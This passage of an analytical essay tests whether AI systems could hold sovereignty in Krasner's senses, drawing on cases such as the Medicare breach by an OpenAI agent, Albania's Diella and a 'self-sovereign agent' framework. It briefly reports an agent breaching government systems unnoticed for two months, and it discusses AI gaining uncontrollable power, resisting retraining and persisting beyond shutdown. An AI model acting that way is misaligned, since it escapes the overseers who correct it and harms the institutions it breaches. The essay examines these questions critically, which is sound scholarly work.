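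It's hard to say how much these incidents weakened states' control. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, and a few dozen unwanted edits to a chemistry wiki don't threaten anyone's border. The late discoveries are more worrying, because they mean the known cases may be a small share of the total. But even a very large number of crossings would not amount to regulating what crosses a border, just as smugglers do not become a customs service by growing in number.

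To regulate anything, the Medicare agent would have had to decide which researchers could download statistics and stop Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, from changing its decisions. If it had done this for an afternoon, the sheet would record control over only that portal and only for that time.

### How governments responded

Governments raised the incidents with the company. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Albanese discussed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. In November, his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator able to penalize companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown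 after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Government agencies also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harm by an AI model it has developed.

All of these measures are aimed at companies. If Australia had lost control of part of its border to a rival, it would have had to bargain with the rival or fight it, as governments in Mexico have had to do with cartels. Nobody in Canberra proposed bargaining with the agent. The government held companies answerable, even though the two-month gap before OpenAI's security team documented the breach suggests that OpenAI didn't have full control of the agent.

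The response also shows that Australia lacked enough information about AI models and enough leverage over their developers. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a study by the prime minister's department, observes that AI developers can see more of their models' behavior than anyone else. It recommends that the government consider requiring companies to report incidents within a set time, and that it encourage them to open research and safety operations in Australia to gain more leverage over them. Territory still matters, because a regulator in Canberra can inspect an office in Sydney much more easily than one in San Francisco.

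The review also tells agencies to limit the number of systems they connect to the internet. Australia may therefore end up with tighter control over its data than before the breach, just as a wave of smuggling can lead a government to hire more customs officers. A crossing doesn't necessarily reduce a state's control of its border permanently.

OpenAI filed an incident report about DSEwiki with the European Commission, which had gained new powers over AI providers in August (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

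A recall would be a clear example of interdependence sovereignty, with the EU regulating the AI model as it would other goods. It would probably work well against a product that Europeans buy. It is less clear that it would have protected DSEwiki, since agents running on computers in another country can reach a German website whether or not anyone in Germany can buy the model behind them. The EU clearly has authority over its market, but its control over visiting agents may be fairly weak. The agents have not gained any of the control the EU lacks, so they fail the test for interdependence sovereignty.

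### AI that screens what others send

AI systems that screen other people's traffic are much better candidates. They already decide what others may send across a border, including which videos people can watch, which payments go through and which shipments an inspector looks at. The remaining question is who can overrule them.

YouTube came close to running an experiment on this in March 2020, when the pandemic sent many of its human reviewers home and it let its software remove more videos without human review. It removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous three months. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 removals, and YouTube restored about 160,000 of those videos, or about half, up from about a quarter before. Later that year, the company went back to relying more on human reviewers.

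For those months, software regulated much of what people in one country could show to people in another, but YouTube kept control. Its staff reversed 160,000 of the software's decisions, and its managers then changed the arrangement because they didn't like the results. Governments can also overrule YouTube. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to give users a way to contest removals, and it forbids them to let software alone decide those complaints.

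Uploaders appealed only about 3 percent of the removals. Nobody reviewed the software's decisions in the other 97 percent, but YouTube still had control because its staff could have restored any of those videos.

At its physical border, Brazil's customs service has used a machine-learning system called SISAM since 2014. The system learns from past import declarations and estimates how likely each new one is to contain an error, such as a wrong tariff code that lowers the duty. Officers use these estimates to decide which shipments to inspect. They can still inspect a shipment that the system rates as low-risk, and their agency can retire the system. SISAM therefore has no interdependence sovereignty of its own, though it has probably increased Brazil's by making the country better at regulating its border.

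A weak point in this kind of oversight is that importers complain, and so prompt a review, only when their goods are held up. If officers inspect only what the system flags, its decisions to let goods through may go unexamined for years, and a fault in those decisions could change what enters the country without anyone noticing. Occasional inspections of randomly chosen shipments are a good remedy, and they are also evidence that the officers are still in charge.

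The operator's ability to overrule the system also depends on what happens when someone switches it off. If everything then passes, the operator can easily overrule a block. If nothing passes, the operator can overrule the system only by closing the border, which is a much harder choice. A port where software directs every crane is in this position unless the staff can still run the cranes themselves. An operator who wants an AI's control to stay delegated should keep the manual controls working and practice using them.

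### A thousand transfers a day

Suppose people send 1,000 transfers a day from one country to another. An AI screens 900 of them and typically blocks 45. The other 100 go through banks that don't use the AI.

In the first version of the example, a group of banks operates the AI, and the group's staff can reverse any decision the AI makes. They review the 45 blocked transfers, release 40 and leave five blocked. The AI didn't control even those five, because the staff could have released them too and chose not to. Similarly, an employee whose boss overturns 40 of her 45 decisions doesn't have sole charge of the other five. All 45 decisions are therefore delegated. They would still be delegated if the staff had reversed none of them, although we would then have less evidence that the staff could reverse them.

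In the second version, nobody can reverse the AI's decisions, not even the banks, the company that built it or the two governments. But the senders of 30 of the 45 blocked transfers try again through a bank that doesn't use the screen, and the money arrives. The AI has stopped only the other 15 transfers.

| Version | Blocked | Reversed | Cross by another route | Stopped | Whose control it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
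| Staff can reverse decisions, and reverse 40 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 5 | The operator's |
| Staff can reverse decisions, but reverse none | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 | The operator's |
| Nobody can reverse decisions | 45 | 0 | 30 | 15 | The AI's |

The AI stops the most transfers in the middle row, where it has no control of its own. An observer who ranked the three cases by transfers stopped would therefore get the order wrong, and would see no difference between the cases if they counted only blocked transfers.

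The last row also shows how easily a true figure can mislead. The AI screens 90 percent of all transfers, which suggests that it controls the border. Its control seems negligible if we look instead at the 1.5 percent it stops, but it never tried to stop most transfers. The one-third figure is the most useful because it compares what the AI prevented with what it tried to prevent.

Even that figure leaves out people who never try. Suppose the senders of another 60 transfers a day give up because they know the screen would block them. The AI then prevents 75 of the 105 transfers it objects to, or about 71 percent. Deterrence is a large part of how real borders work, since most travelers leave banned fruit at home. It is difficult to measure because nobody records the transfers that people didn't send. A researcher could estimate it roughly by comparing traffic before and after the AI changes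 a rule.

On the strict reading, the AI in the last row fails because it isn't a public authority, even though the border is a real one between two countries.

On the functional reading, the answer is "partly", because that reading counts a network only if it is hard to leave, and two thirds of the blocked senders found another route. If the screened banks were the only route, all 45 transfers would fail and the answer would be a clear yes. Krasner's definition sets no threshold, and customs services also miss a lot, so "partly" with the figures beside it is more informative than a yes or a no.

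The AI must also apply a rule. If it blocked 45 transfers at random, it would cause just as much trouble, but no sender could comply, and nobody would say it was regulating the traffic, just as nobody would say a storm that closes an airport is regulating entry to a country.

### The objection that this is only power

Philpott doesn't accept that interdependence sovereignty is sovereignty. In his view, it involves "mere power, not constitutional authority", and scholars who thought open borders were eroding sovereignty had confused it with control. Robert Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, reads the concept similarly, saying that what Krasner calls control resembles the crude view of power as the ability to determine outcomes. If Philpott is right, an AI that meets only this test is not sovereign, even if, like a well-armed gang, it is powerful and governments have good reason to fear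 it.

The political scientist Janice Thomson had made a similar argument in *State Sovereignty in International Relations* (1995). She pointed out that states' control over particular activities has varied greatly over the centuries, while their claim to final political authority has lasted. If sovereignty meant control, states would be gaining and losing it all the time. She therefore proposed basing the concept of sovereignty on the authority to make and enforce rules.

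Thomson's proposal is more useful for judging an AI because it separates writing rules from enforcing them. YouTube's software enforces rules that people at the company write, just as a speed camera enforces a limit that a legislature set. The AI in the last version of the transfer example might do both, if it worked out for itself which payments to refuse. It would still fail Thomson's test, because nobody has acknowledged its right to do either.

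Krasner's defenders usually reply that he was cataloguing how people use the word "sovereignty", and many people do use it for control of borders. This is a good defense, and Philpott, who disagrees with Krasner about the word but not the facts, largely accepts it. He says that unanimity is too high a standard when there are so many definitions, and he calls the typology as thorough and useful a catalog as any scholar has offered.

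But the reply does little for an AI. A catalog records what people call sovereignty, and fitting one entry doesn't give an entity the rights that go with the others. This entry also leaves out authority only because nobody in the globalization debate doubted that states had the right to manage their borders. Nobody assumes that an AI has such a right, so an AI still has to show that it has one, even though Krasner's definition doesn't mention it. Philpott's objection is therefore stronger against an AI than against a government, and "interdependence control", the name on the sheet, is a safer description than "interdependence sovereignty".

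The AI's lack of a right to control transfers could also make its control harder to keep. Keohane argues that power without authority is costly and difficult to sustain, and he cites Roman rule around the Black Sea, where Roman greed undermined the legitimacy of Rome's authority and opened the way to a challenge. Similarly, senders in the transfer example may look for another route if they think the AI has no right to block their payments, while those who accept its rules mostly won't. But Keohane's examples are empires, which had to pay and feed the people who enforced their rule. An AI can check one more transfer at almost no cost, so it might keep control without consent for longer than Rome could.

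A government could also give an AI the right to decide what crosses a border, as England did with a trading company. Krasner mentions the East India Company, whose political power and military force rivaled those of many governments in the eighteenth century. The Company also held a legal monopoly on English trade with Asia, so it had an acknowledged right to keep other English merchants out. But that right came from the Crown and Parliament, and Parliament ended most of the monopoly on trade with India in 1813. An AI with a similar charter would have authority over what crosses a border, but its control would be delegated as long as the government could revoke the charter at will. To have both the right and control of its own, the AI would need acceptance from someone who couldn't simply switch it off, such as the people who live under its rules.

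## Testing domestic sovereignty: who obeys, and whether they accept a right to rule

Suppose an AI manages a dry region's water supply and sets a daily limit for every household. Almost everyone keeps to the limit, perhaps because they think the AI is entitled to ration water, or perhaps because it closes the valve once a household has used its share. Domestic sovereignty, the meaning Krasner traces to Bodin and Hobbes, requires both control and authority. The households' behavior is good evidence of control but very little evidence of authority.

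### Obedience that people think they owe

In *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* (2003), the political scientist David Lake describes authority as a relationship in which one party gives commands and the other complies voluntarily, because both understand that there is an obligation to comply. The party giving commands may still be able to use force, as most governments can when they collect taxes. But a command of the form "do this, or die" has no authority, however reliably people obey it.

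Lake adds that an authoritative command, unlike advice, needs no justification of its own. A driver follows a navigation app because she expects its route to be faster, and she ignores the app when she knows a better route. If a police officer waves her onto a slower road, she goes without asking why. People who take an AI's suggestions about their health or savings are mostly treating it like the navigation app. It has authority over them only if they follow a decision even when they think it is wrong, because they believe the AI was entitled to make it.

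Lake defines the strength of authority as how far a command can depart from the subject's own preferences before the subject stops complying voluntarily. A ruler who can only get people to do what they would have done anyway has very little authority. No ruler has unlimited authority, since there is always some command that people would defy.

Suppose an AI settles disputes on a website for freelance translators. In one month, it orders 100 translators to give refunds that they consider unfair, and all 100 clients get their money. In 70 cases, the AI deducts the refund from the translator's balance on the site. Another 12 translators pay because the site would otherwise suspend them, and 10 pay because the site gives prompt payers a discount on fees. The last 8 could ignore the order without losing anything, but they pay because they think the AI has the right to decide.

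The AI has complete control over these refunds, but it has clear authority over only 8 of the translators. It engineered, coerced or bought the compliance of the other 92. Some of them may also accept its authority, because people can have more than one reason to comply. For example, many employers deduct income tax before paying wages, and most of their workers still think the state has a right to tax them.

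Lake points out that people who break a rule may still accept the punishment as legitimate, so a researcher could look at how people react to penalties. A driver caught speeding may resent the fine and still agree that the police have the right to impose it. If suspended translators agree that the site had the right to suspend them, the AI's authority extends well beyond those 8. If they talk about the site as shopkeepers talk about a protection racket, the AI's authority probably doesn't extend that far.

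### Three possible populations

An AI could rule other AI agents, the users of a system it runs, or people through a public office. Rules, sanctions and acceptance would differ across these populations.

| Subjects | A rule | A sanction | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People governed by an AI in public office | A binding decision, such as which company wins a road contract | A fine, or a ban from future contracts | Losers may appeal, but they treat the decision as binding |
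| Users of a system an AI runs | A condition that applies to every user | Suspension, or loss of money held on the system | Users abide by decisions against them even when they could get around them |
| Other AI agents | An instruction that binds agents with different goals | Loss of computing power or access | Agents comply at a cost to their own goals, though nobody trained them to defer |

Only the first population lives in a territory under public authorities, so the other two can pass only on the functional reading.

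### An AI in public office

Albania gave an AI the title of minister in September 2025. The system, called Diella, had started that January as a chatbot on the state's website for public services. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption.

A week later, Diella addressed parliament from the chamber's screens, shown as an animated woman in traditional dress. The German broadcaster DW quotes her as saying, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes another line, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". These lines are poor evidence of what Diella is, because other people may write the script, as DW notes in a later report on the actress who is suing over the use of her face and voice.

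The presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella, Tirana Times reported. Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to a DW article reprinted by Vox News. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees concerning Diella. The court refused in October 2026, and the decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026).

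In rejecting the challenge, the court treated Diella as a tool rather than approving an AI minister. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's full announcement, which states that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The full judgment followed in November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes its finding that Diella is a program with no legal capacity or rights. The court held that the rules about who may become a minister don't apply to Diella, because it is an instrument for processing data on public contracts. It isn't a ministry either, because it has no organization, independent finances or legal responsibility for what it does.

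The government therefore won largely because the majority did not consider Diella a minister. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional. Rama seems to share the majority's view of Diella, since he called it an AI "instrument" at the United Nations in September, as Zëri reported.

Diella gets a "no" for both domestic authority and domestic control. A company that loses a tender and accepts the result accepts the Albanian state's right to award contracts. The sheet should name the prime minister as the holder of the legal power and also mention the state agency that built the system, because whoever configures the software for tenders can influence who wins them. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency is under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme.

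Diella would be a far stronger candidate if officials kept following its decisions after the prime minister told them to stop, as officials in many countries do with judges' decisions.

In 2025, the startup Sensay announced that AI replicas of historical figures would govern an island in the Philippines, with Marcus Aurelius as head of state and Winston Churchill as prime minister. But the island is Philippine territory, and a landowner there has no power to repeal Philippine law. The company also decides which replicas sit on the council and could replace them all at any time.

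### Users of a system that an AI runs

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta have both argued that large technology firms already hold something like a state's power. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) groups the two arguments together, but they bear on different parts of the test. Bremmer focuses mainly on how the firms deal with governments and treats them as a new kind of geopolitical actor. If he is right, governments have to take account of what Amazon or Microsoft decides, but it doesn't follow that anyone thinks these firms have a right to rule.

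Lehdonvirta's *Cloud Empires* (2022) is closer to domestic sovereignty, because it is about how platforms treat the people who use and work on them. He argues that the firms rule the internet like autocrats, and he calls users and workers the "hapless subjects of online economic empires". Platforms do make rules, judge disputes and punish offenders, but hapless subjects presumably obey because they have nowhere else to go. His argument therefore supports a mark for control but gives us reason to doubt the mark for authority.

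Both claims are also controversial. Coroado, another scholar whom Singh and Reuel discuss, does not expect technology firms to replace states, because those with economic power don't necessarily aim to replace political power and may not be able to. Even if Bremmer and Lehdonvirta are right, the ruler in their accounts is a company, and an AI that enforces the company's rules has only delegated control.

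A better candidate would be an AI that kept running a ride-hailing app after the company behind it went bankrupt, paying for servers out of commissions. It would set fares and suspend drivers, and nobody could overrule it. Drivers might comply only because the app brings them passengers. But suppose a driver whom the AI has suspended for a week stays off the road because he thinks it was entitled to suspend him, even though he could easily log in with his cousin's account. If most drivers behaved like this, the AI would have some authority over them, though only over their work and not over where they live or whom they marry.

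### Other AI agents

AI agents already take orders from other AI agents. In a common arrangement, one agent divides a programming job among several others and checks their work. Lake's measure of authority is hard to apply here because it requires a subject whose preferences can differ from the command. If an agent has no preference except to carry out its instructions, it obeys without acknowledging anyone's authority.

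AI agents with different owners are a more interesting case. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent disagree about a late delivery and take the dispute to an AI arbitrator, which awards the supplier $5,000. The purchasing agent pays, but with the hospital's money, and the hospital chose to let its agent use the arbitrator, so any acceptance of the arbitrator's right to rule is the hospital's.

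The best-known supposed society of agents is Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there announced a religion and a republic. The security company Wiz later found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI or a person. A republic on a forum can also impose only the sanctions that the forum's owner allows. The owner could delete it, and the people running the agents could end it by switching them off.

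Agents would be a real population if they had goals of their own and accepted rulings that set those goals back. Even then, their acceptance might not last, because a developer could retrain them and quickly change what the whole population accepts, which no government has ever managed to do to its citizens. An AI's freedom from its developer falls under Westphalian sovereignty, but here it matters for the subjects as well as the ruler.

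### What the East India Company had

The East India Company controlled trade and also governed people. By the nineteenth century, it had a private army and a governance structure and collected taxes, as Singh and Reuel note. It ruled tens of millions of people, most of whom had never been its customers.

The Company began in 1600 with a charter from Elizabeth I, which made a group of London merchants into a single legal person that could own property, go to court and outlive its members. The charter also let the Company make rules for its own people and enforce them with fines and imprisonment. Albania's court found almost exactly these features missing in Diella, which owns nothing, is accountable for nothing and has no legal capacity. People in England also already accepted Elizabeth's right to grant the charter.

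But the queen had no right to tax peasants in Bengal, so her charter couldn't give the Company one. The Company got that right from the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, who granted it the revenues of Bengal in 1765. He had very little choice, because its troops had defeated him and his allies. Still, the Company evidently thought it needed a title as well as soldiers, since it wanted the grant and went on minting coins in his name until 1835.

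The title did not secure much loyalty. When Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled in 1857, many of them rallied to the last Mughal emperor, who had almost no control left but still had some authority. The Company had ruled northern India for decades with plenty of control, but its authority was shallow. Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown the following year.

An AI that controlled a province today would be worse off than the East India Company was in 1765. It would have no charter making it a legal person and no grant from a ruler the inhabitants recognized. It would also lack the Company's thousands of officials, who could negotiate with local notables and whom Parliament could put on trial.

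### Giving an AI a right to rule

A state could make an AI a legal person with defined powers, as Elizabeth did for the merchants. The Albanian ruling suggests that this would require changing the constitution, not just issuing a decree. The grant would also have to be hard to withdraw. Judges are a helpful model because governments appoint them but usually can't dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. If a constitution made an AI the final judge of election disputes and only a referendum could remove it, the AI would hold its office about as securely as a judge does, provided that no official could shut it down.

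Authority can also develop without anyone granting it. William of Normandy took England by force in 1066, and within a few generations most of the English regarded the Crown as their rightful ruler. An AI might gain control more quietly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labor and thought, people's means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, can gradually weaken. Nobody would have decided to hand over power, but people who had grown up with the arrangement might come to think the AI had a right to rule, much as most of us think about the governments we were born under.

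A public argument broke out in November 2026 over whether people should deliberately hand over such power. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some employees of the AI company Anthropic that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

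Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

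Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

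Amodei mainly objected that the report had confused an AI governing society with an AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This is close to the distinction between authority and control. A self-driving car controls the steering, but the passenger chooses the destination and has no duty to obey the car.

The distinction is harder to apply to some of the life-critical decisions Amodei mentioned. If an AI decides which of two patients gets the only available liver, it completes a task and also rules on other people's lives. The family of the patient who doesn't get the liver would have to accept the AI's right to decide, and a better record of predicting survival would not by itself give the AI that right.

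The argument also largely left out who could give an AI authority over people. Anthropic's employees have no authority over the people of Canada, so they cannot give it to an AI, just as Elizabeth could not grant the right to tax Bengal. Canadians could do so through their own institutions, and Amodei's insistence on democratic processes at least recognizes that the decision belongs to the people who would be governed.

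### Ruling people who cannot follow the reasoning

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether an AI vastly more capable than the people it ruled could have legitimate authority. He uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better gives someone a right to rule. For example, a dentist knows more about her patients' teeth than they do, but that doesn't give her the right to order them into treatment.

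Rost makes the case as favorable to the AI as he can. His imagined system has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend it, its mandate expires unless they renew it, and it sincerely tries to do what they asked. He applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research and finds that this arrangement fails four for structural reasons.

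Better design might fix two of the failures. The AI's success would tempt legislatures to keep widening its mandate, but independent reviewers could enforce limits. A single AI could also fail catastrophically, but several AIs might check one another. Rost thinks the other two failures call for new theory. Citizens could not assess the AI's justifications if they couldn't understand them. They also could not effectively contest its decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are not free if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used.

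Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could never follow. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosing the method could in principle have solved that problem, but disclosure would not help if no human could understand the AI's reasoning.

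The most promising reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people need to judge only its results. Few voters understand a central bank's models, but legislators and their advisers can see whether inflation is under control. Rost objects that a vastly superior AI might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also influence the measures by which people judged it. This objection applies strongly to an AI that runs an economy, but much less to one with a narrow job and results anyone can see.

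Rost considers the objection that his tests are rigged because they come from democratic theory and he applies them to a ruler nobody can understand. He replies that they give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. But this shows only that the tests can distinguish between human institutions. His better reply is that the ruler's failures show that democratic theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

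Rost asks whether people *should* accept an AI's rule, while the mark for domestic authority records whether they *do*. Many Europeans once believed that kings ruled by divine right, which gave kings real authority even though they would have failed most of Rost's tests. An AI could gain authority in the same way. But if it also shaped what people knew about its performance, it would be partly producing their acceptance itself, somewhat as the arbitrator took refunds straight from the translators' balances. An AI that rations water is easier to judge, because everyone can tell whether the taps still run in August.

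## Testing Westphalian sovereignty: freedom from outside authority

Every household in a dry region might accept an AI's right to ration water, even though a company abroad could rewrite the AI's rules overnight. The AI would then have domestic authority but not Westphalian sovereignty, because an outsider would be part of its authority structures.

### In fact or by right

The sheet has separate marks for exclusion in fact (*de facto*) and exclusion by right (*de jure*) because Krasner's definition covers both. Yet he treats this kind of sovereignty as a matter of authority, not control, and excluding someone in fact seems a lot like control. A legal right alone doesn't keep a foreign marshal out of the defense ministry. This rarely causes trouble with states, since nearly all of them have the right and we only need to ask whether someone has breached it. An AI starts without the right,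 so the verdict depends on whether we give more weight to exclusion in fact or exclusion by right.

| Case | If fact is enough | If right is enough | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that its developer can retrain | No | No | No |
| A copy of a model that its developer has lost and cannot influence | Yes | No | No |
| An AI with a legal charter of independence, whose developer secretly kept a way in | No | Yes | No |
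| An AI with the same charter and no secret way in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poland in the 1950s | No | Yes | No |

Krasner's cases suggest that Westphalian sovereignty requires independence from outside authority both in law and in fact. He says Poland lacked this kind of sovereignty although it was legally independent, and that Andorra's is incomplete because France and Spain appoint its judges, even though they do so lawfully.

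Krasner's later comment *Recognition Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* describes a state's autonomy as its authority structures being "not subject to decisions taken by external actors". That wording doesn't mention a right to exclude those actors, so the lost copy in the table would satisfy it. Krasner probably didn't intend to lower the standard, because he was describing an ideal state, which would have the right anyway. An AI that is free from outside authority only in fact, not by right, should be marked as such, and calling it a Westphalian sovereign would be misleading.

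### What an AI has instead of a government

A state's authority structures include its constitution, legislature and courts. On the functional reading, an AI's counterpart is whatever determines its goals, its rules and whether it keeps running. A language model gets its goals mostly from training, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers used to compute its responses. Its rules come partly from training and partly from an operator's written instructions. It keeps running only while someone provides computers and electricity.

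Several outsiders may have authority over the model. The developer can retrain it, and the company whose machines it runs on can close the account. A court can order either of them to act, and a state can change the law that all three follow.

An actor can affect an AI without being part of its authority structures. If a host doubles its prices and the AI decides to do less work, the host has pressured the AI, but the AI made the decision through its own procedures. The host would be helping to govern the AI if it added a line to the AI's instructions telling it never to buy from a competitor.

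An AI's continued operation is harder to classify. When the British government suspended Northern Ireland's parliament in 1972, it used a power it held under UK law. A host has similar authority if its contract lets it end an AI's operation by closing an account, and being subject to that contract makes the AI less sovereign. A thief who steals the server is more like an invader, so being vulnerable to theft doesn't reduce the AI's sovereignty.

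### Four ways to lose autonomy

States compromise their own autonomy, or others compromise it, in four ways, and each has a possible AI counterpart. The state cases below are Krasner's, and the AI cases are new.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which took effect in 1953, is an example of a convention. Krasner reports that the commission set up to hear complaints received about 4,000 communications a year, and that decisions by the commission and the related court changed detention practices in Belgium and trial procedures in Sweden. An independent AI could likewise promise to open its records to inspectors and obey their rulings, whether or not other AIs did the same. Without inspectors, the promise might change nothing, as with many of the human rights agreements that the Soviet bloc ratified.

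In 1895, Serbia agreed with its creditors to create a commission to oversee its income from tobacco, salt, petroleum and some other sources, in return for consolidating its loans. Four of the six members were Serbian, and a German and a Frenchman represented the foreign bondholders. An AI that runs a translation business might similarly borrow money for computing time and give the lender two of the six votes on its budget. This would compromise its autonomy in a way that a simple promise to repay would not. Krasner points out that Renaissance bankers charged rulers high interest and stayed out of their governments, and that the rulers often defaulted. An AI that valued its independence might have to pay higher interest too.

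South Africa is an example of a state under coercion, having faced United Nations sanctions over apartheid from 1962 to 1994. A host would be coercing an AI if it threatened to close the AI's account unless the AI let the host approve its rules from then on. The AI could refuse and lose the account. In Krasner's view, coercion leaves its target worse off even if the target refuses, because it can no longer keep both its old policy and its old access.

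Under imposition, the target has no such choice. The United States sent troops to Haiti nine times, by Krasner's count, and it imposed constitutions and took over customs collection in parts of the Caribbean and Central America. The equivalent for an independent AI is someone gaining full access to its weights and rewriting its goals.

The AI in each of these examples is already independent. A convention or a contract requires a party that could have refused, so when a company announces that its chatbot has "agreed" to an audit, the company is the party that has agreed. Coercion likewise requires a target that can resist. Of the four, only imposition might describe what developers do to AI systems now.

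### Is retraining an outside intervention?

Suppose a developer finds that its model flatters people and retrains it to be more honest. This resembles imposition in that the model had no say and could not refuse. It also resembles the Canadian government reorganizing its tax office, which has no say either, and nobody considers that outside interference. Whether retraining is imposition depends on whether we take the polity to be the model alone or the company that includes the model.

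The rule about delegated control settles most cases. If the developer can overrule the model at will, there is no separate polity to intervene in, and retraining is ordinary self-government by the developer. But an AI might have run a payment network for ten years without anyone being able to overrule it. If its original developer then found a way in and replaced its goals, that would be imposition, even if the engineers used the same retraining procedure.

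A model's first training is a harder case, because the model doesn't exist beforehand. Krasner discusses a similar case from 1832, when Britain, France and Russia decided that the new state of Greece would be a monarchy, made an under-age Bavarian prince its king, and required the state to protect religious minorities. Krasner counts this as imposition even though Greece was not yet a recognized state, because it limited the autonomy of whatever state emerged.

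By that reasoning, a developer who chooses a model's goals has limited the autonomy of the resulting model. But the first training seems more like founding a state than conquering one, because a model before then is a set of more or less random numbers, with no plans to override. The Greeks, by contrast, already existed in 1832 and had fought a long war partly over who would govern them.

How an entity was founded matters less than whether it can later change what was imposed on it. The Greeks had a Bavarian king imposed on them in 1832, but they deposed him in 1862. A model that can never revise the goals its developer gave it has no similar option.

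Whichever side of the dispute is right, any model that its developer can retrain fails the test of excluding outside authority in fact. If the developer is an outsider, an outsider can rewrite the model's goals, and if the developer is an insider, the model isn't a separate entity that could exclude anyone. The only open question is whether retraining takes away something the model had.

Classing an intervention as imposition doesn't imply that it was wrong. After the First World War, the victorious powers required Poland to protect its minorities, and one provision barred Saturday elections so that Jewish citizens wouldn't have to break the Sabbath to vote. Krasner classes this as imposition because Poland's would-be rulers would have had no state to rule if they had refused, but many people would approve of it. Similarly, someone could think it right to retrain a dangerous AI by force and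 still agree that this ended its autonomy.

### The self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI that could keep itself going without any person's continued involvement. It would have four properties:

- operational independence, meaning that it works without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy, meaning that it obtains and spends enough money and computing power to sustain itself;
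- persistence, meaning that no single party could easily end its operation;
- adaptive capability, meaning that it changes its methods as conditions change.

They expect agents to acquire these properties gradually, and they define four levels. The last column below adds what would still limit the agent's independence at each level.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
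| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with software tools | A sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Cover its own costs | Its host can shut it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Persistent | Continue without depending on one host | It copes badly when markets or platforms change |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own methods and code | Its developer chose its highest goals |

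"Sovereign" has a narrower meaning here than in Krasner's work. All four properties describe what the agent can do, and none requires anyone to recognize its right to do it. At most, an agent with all four would pass the test for excluding outside authority in practice.

Even that mark is doubtful. To keep their risk analysis manageable, Qu and colleagues assume that their agent pursues objectives specified by its developer and doesn't rewrite them. It could switch from writing articles to trading shares, but it could not give up the goal of making money. American occupiers drafted most of Japan's postwar constitution, but Japan has been free to amend it since the occupation ended in 1952, whereas the Level 4 agent has no power to change its objectives.

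If the developer has disappeared, no outsider still governs the agent, and it may well exclude outside authority in fact. Its weakness is then that it may not be acting on its own account. It would resemble the program that keeps deleting files after its operator has died, though much more resourceful.

#### The break-even condition

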